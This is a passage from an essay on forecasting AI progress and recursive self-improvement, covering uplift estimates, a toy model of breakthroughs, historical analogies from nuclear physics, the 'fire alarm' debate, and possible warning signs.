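The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median guesses: a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The second uses a present uplift of 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound. The third uses the average uplift of 4 that Anthropic staff reported, with a doubling time of 3.5 months from the same surveys.

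| Present uplift | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 44 months |
| 4× | 3.5 months | 9 months |

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three separate measurements would be, because he guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. Their dates are also conditional on companies going as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown.

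### A forecast with invented numbers

None of these models includes breakthroughs as separate events. A much simpler model can show why that matters. Suppose that over five years:

- training compute grows fourfold a year, which adds 3.0 orders of magnitude;
- small improvements make software 1.5 times as efficient each year, which adds 0.9;
- tenfold breakthroughs arrive at random, one every five years on average, which adds 1.0.

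If an average of one breakthrough is expected in the period, the chance of exactly n is e⁻¹ / n!, which gives a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Now suppose compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year and nothing else changes.

| | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Small improvements | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breakthroughs, on average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
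| Total | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Breakthroughs' share | 20% | 36% |
| Total with no breakthrough | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Total with two breakthroughs | 5.9 | 3.8 |

When compute grows more slowly, progress falls by more than two orders of magnitude and depends more on luck. One breakthrough equals about 15 months of other progress when compute grows fast, and about 34 months when it grows slowly. Two breakthroughs with slow compute growth give almost as much progress as none with fast growth.

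The frequency of breakthroughs is also a guess. If a forecaster counts only the transformer and reasoning models as breakthroughs of this size in the past ten years, the average is one every five years, as assumed. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 breakthroughs per five years.

The most serious omission is that breakthroughs may need compute. Some ideas show their value only at large scale, so researchers can miss them in small tests and need chips to run larger ones. If the frequency of breakthroughs fell in proportion to the logarithmic growth rate of compute, the expected number in the slow case would be only 0.3, and the chance of none would rise to 75%. The total would be 2.1 orders of magnitude, with 14% of it from breakthroughs. Their share would then fall when growth in compute slowed, whereas in the first result it rose.

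If small improvements also slowed in proportion, the total would be only 1.4. Whitfill and colleagues make a similar assumption about all software progress. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they calculate that AI could complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

This may be too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they might look for different methods. The paper also reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so a slowdown is a realistic case to plan for.

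The small model also assumes that a breakthrough gives the same advantage at every compute budget, although the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It assumes that improvements don't overlap and that breakthroughs arrive independently, whereas one that automated research could make the next arrive sooner. Adding orders of magnitude doesn't work for a breakthrough that enables a capability the old method couldn't reach.

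### Rutherford and Szilard

Nuclear power is the usual example of a decisive step that experts failed to foresee. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction that Fermi's team later achieved.

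Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Extrapolating from those experiments would have supported his conclusion. The neutron, which made Szilard's idea possible, had been discovered only a year earlier in Rutherford's own laboratory.

But Szilard's idea wasn't enough, because he didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission more than five years later, and Fermi's reactor started in December 1942. Anyone who understood the idea in 1933 therefore had nine years' warning. Few people understood it, partly because Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

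American physicists stopped publishing on fission during the war to keep their work secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of papers, inferred that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The final step was also much easier to predict than the idea. Fermi's team had a good theory of k and could measure it while it was still below 1. AI researchers have neither a good theory of self-improvement nor a comparable way to measure it.

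### Is there a fire alarm?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI would make most people agree that it was close. He began by describing an experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps partly because everyone hears it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish for leaving.

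Yudkowsky expected no clear warning before the decisive step in AI because even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, then flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a long silence, only two tried to answer.

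The researcher Katja Grace replied in 2021 that people often act on serious risks without anything like a fire alarm. On this view, people can have warning of a risk before they all agree about it. With climate change, for example, no single event settled the question for everyone, but many governments and companies responded as evidence accumulated.

Expert opinion would give poor warning of the decisive step, because forecasts depend on how the question is framed. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for fully automating every occupation.

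A clear sign may also fail to get attention. *AI 2027* predicted that the public would become much more concerned with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this the forecast's largest error, because the survey it used showed no increase. The forecasters suspect they chose a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than a year earlier. Whether concern failed to rise or the survey missed the rise, public opinion may be a poor signal that the decisive step is close.

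### Why a threshold near 1 is hard to locate

For AI self-improvement on fixed hardware, the decisive step could be r rising above 1, where returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. Early progress looks almost the same whether r is slightly below or slightly above 1. The table uses the growth model described earlier and assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

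| r | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.5 months | 23 months |
| 0.9 | 9.7 months | 43 months |

The two cases differ by little more than a month once software has become eight times as efficient, and by 20 months once it is a thousand times as efficient.

Measuring r directly is no easier. If research effort grows threefold a year, r is 1.1 when software improves 3.3-fold a year and 0.9 when it improves 2.7-fold. Published central estimates of software progress range from about 3-fold to 20-fold, so researchers would need far more precise estimates to tell these two values of r apart.

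The growth of research effort is also uncertain. The r of 1 calculated earlier assumes that effort grows threefold a year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If those models averaged 5% of research spending, which is an invented figure, total research effort would have grown about 2.2-fold in that time instead of 1.7-fold. Unless software progress sped up as well, the estimate of r would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

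Forecasters' estimates reflect this uncertainty. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, as with METR's unpublished evidence about Anthropic. Kokotajlo also wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing to slightly earlier dates, but readers could not weigh it. Companies could similarly hide a breakthrough for months, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

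Public tests may also stop working when people need them most. Longer tasks cost more to create, and METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027. Outsiders might then not be able to tell steady exponential growth from the start of something much faster.

### Trends that forecasters extrapolated well

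In AI, people who extrapolated trends have often done better than those who expected the trends to break. The AI Futures Project points to three early forecasters who compared computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg has given a 50% chance that it will do so by 2028. Both dates look much more plausible now than they did then, though neither has arrived. Hans Moravec's record is mixed. In 1988, he wrongly expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and he later moved his date to 2040.

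Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's biological anchors forecast because he expected a paradigm shift that wouldn't fit a trend of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such shift has happened. It finds only two clear bends in the trends, one in training compute around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But Yudkowsky also said that progress could come sooner than Cotra expected, through either current methods or a new paradigm. He was right that her date was too late, even though the new paradigm hasn't appeared.

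Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* also did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted an increase in AI propaganda, which hadn't happened.

*AI 2027*, which his group published in April 2025, can be checked more systematically because it gives dates for many of its predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the measures and how its forecasters combine them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

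According to the update, the scenario was right that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. The gap between the best Chinese and American models also looks close to the predicted six months. But China hasn't combined its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026, and American companies' security is weaker than predicted.

These are good results for such a specific forecast, but the forecasters graded their own work, and they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began. More importantly, *AI 2027* is famous for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress explodes, and those events come later. A scenario without an explosion could have predicted much the same progress up to mid-2026.

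Other forecasters have recently erred in the opposite direction. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 again exceeded expectations, which by then took those models into account.

Extrapolation also requires choosing which period's trend to extend. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have been growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and, like Popst, expects growth to slow as the scaling of reinforcement learning reaches its limits. In the AI Futures model, with Kokotajlo's other inputs from 2025, continuing the long-run exponential gave an Automated Coder in 2034, while continuing the faster recent trend gave 2030.

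### What would give warning

No single measurement would be enough, but several observations would be worth taking seriously, especially if they came together:

- Time horizons double faster and faster on real tasks that take people weeks or months. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters says that clear evidence of this would move their dates much earlier.
- Controlled trials, rather than staff surveys, find that AI's speed-up of programming keeps doubling every few months. The speed-up would also have to extend to choosing and interpreting experiments.
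- Each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than the 15% threshold described earlier.
- Software keeps improving at the same pace when a company's compute stops growing. Davidson's proposed comparison of old and new methods at the same budgets would help show this.
- A new method beats the old one by a wider margin at each larger size, a sign of a steeper scaling curve.
- AI improves with practice on an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person does. Kokotajlo says that evidence on this could change his forecast a lot in either direction.
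- Companies stop publishing on a subject that recently interested them, or move many researchers and chips to it without explanation.

Companies could measure most of these before outsiders could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an easy first step: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but changes in them over time could show whether compute was becoming more or less of a limit.

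Most of these signs would give the most warning if self-improvement started gradually. They could easily fail to reveal the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, which would need little compute. Testing unusual methods at several small sizes, including methods that can't yet compete with language models, would give the best chance of noticing it early.
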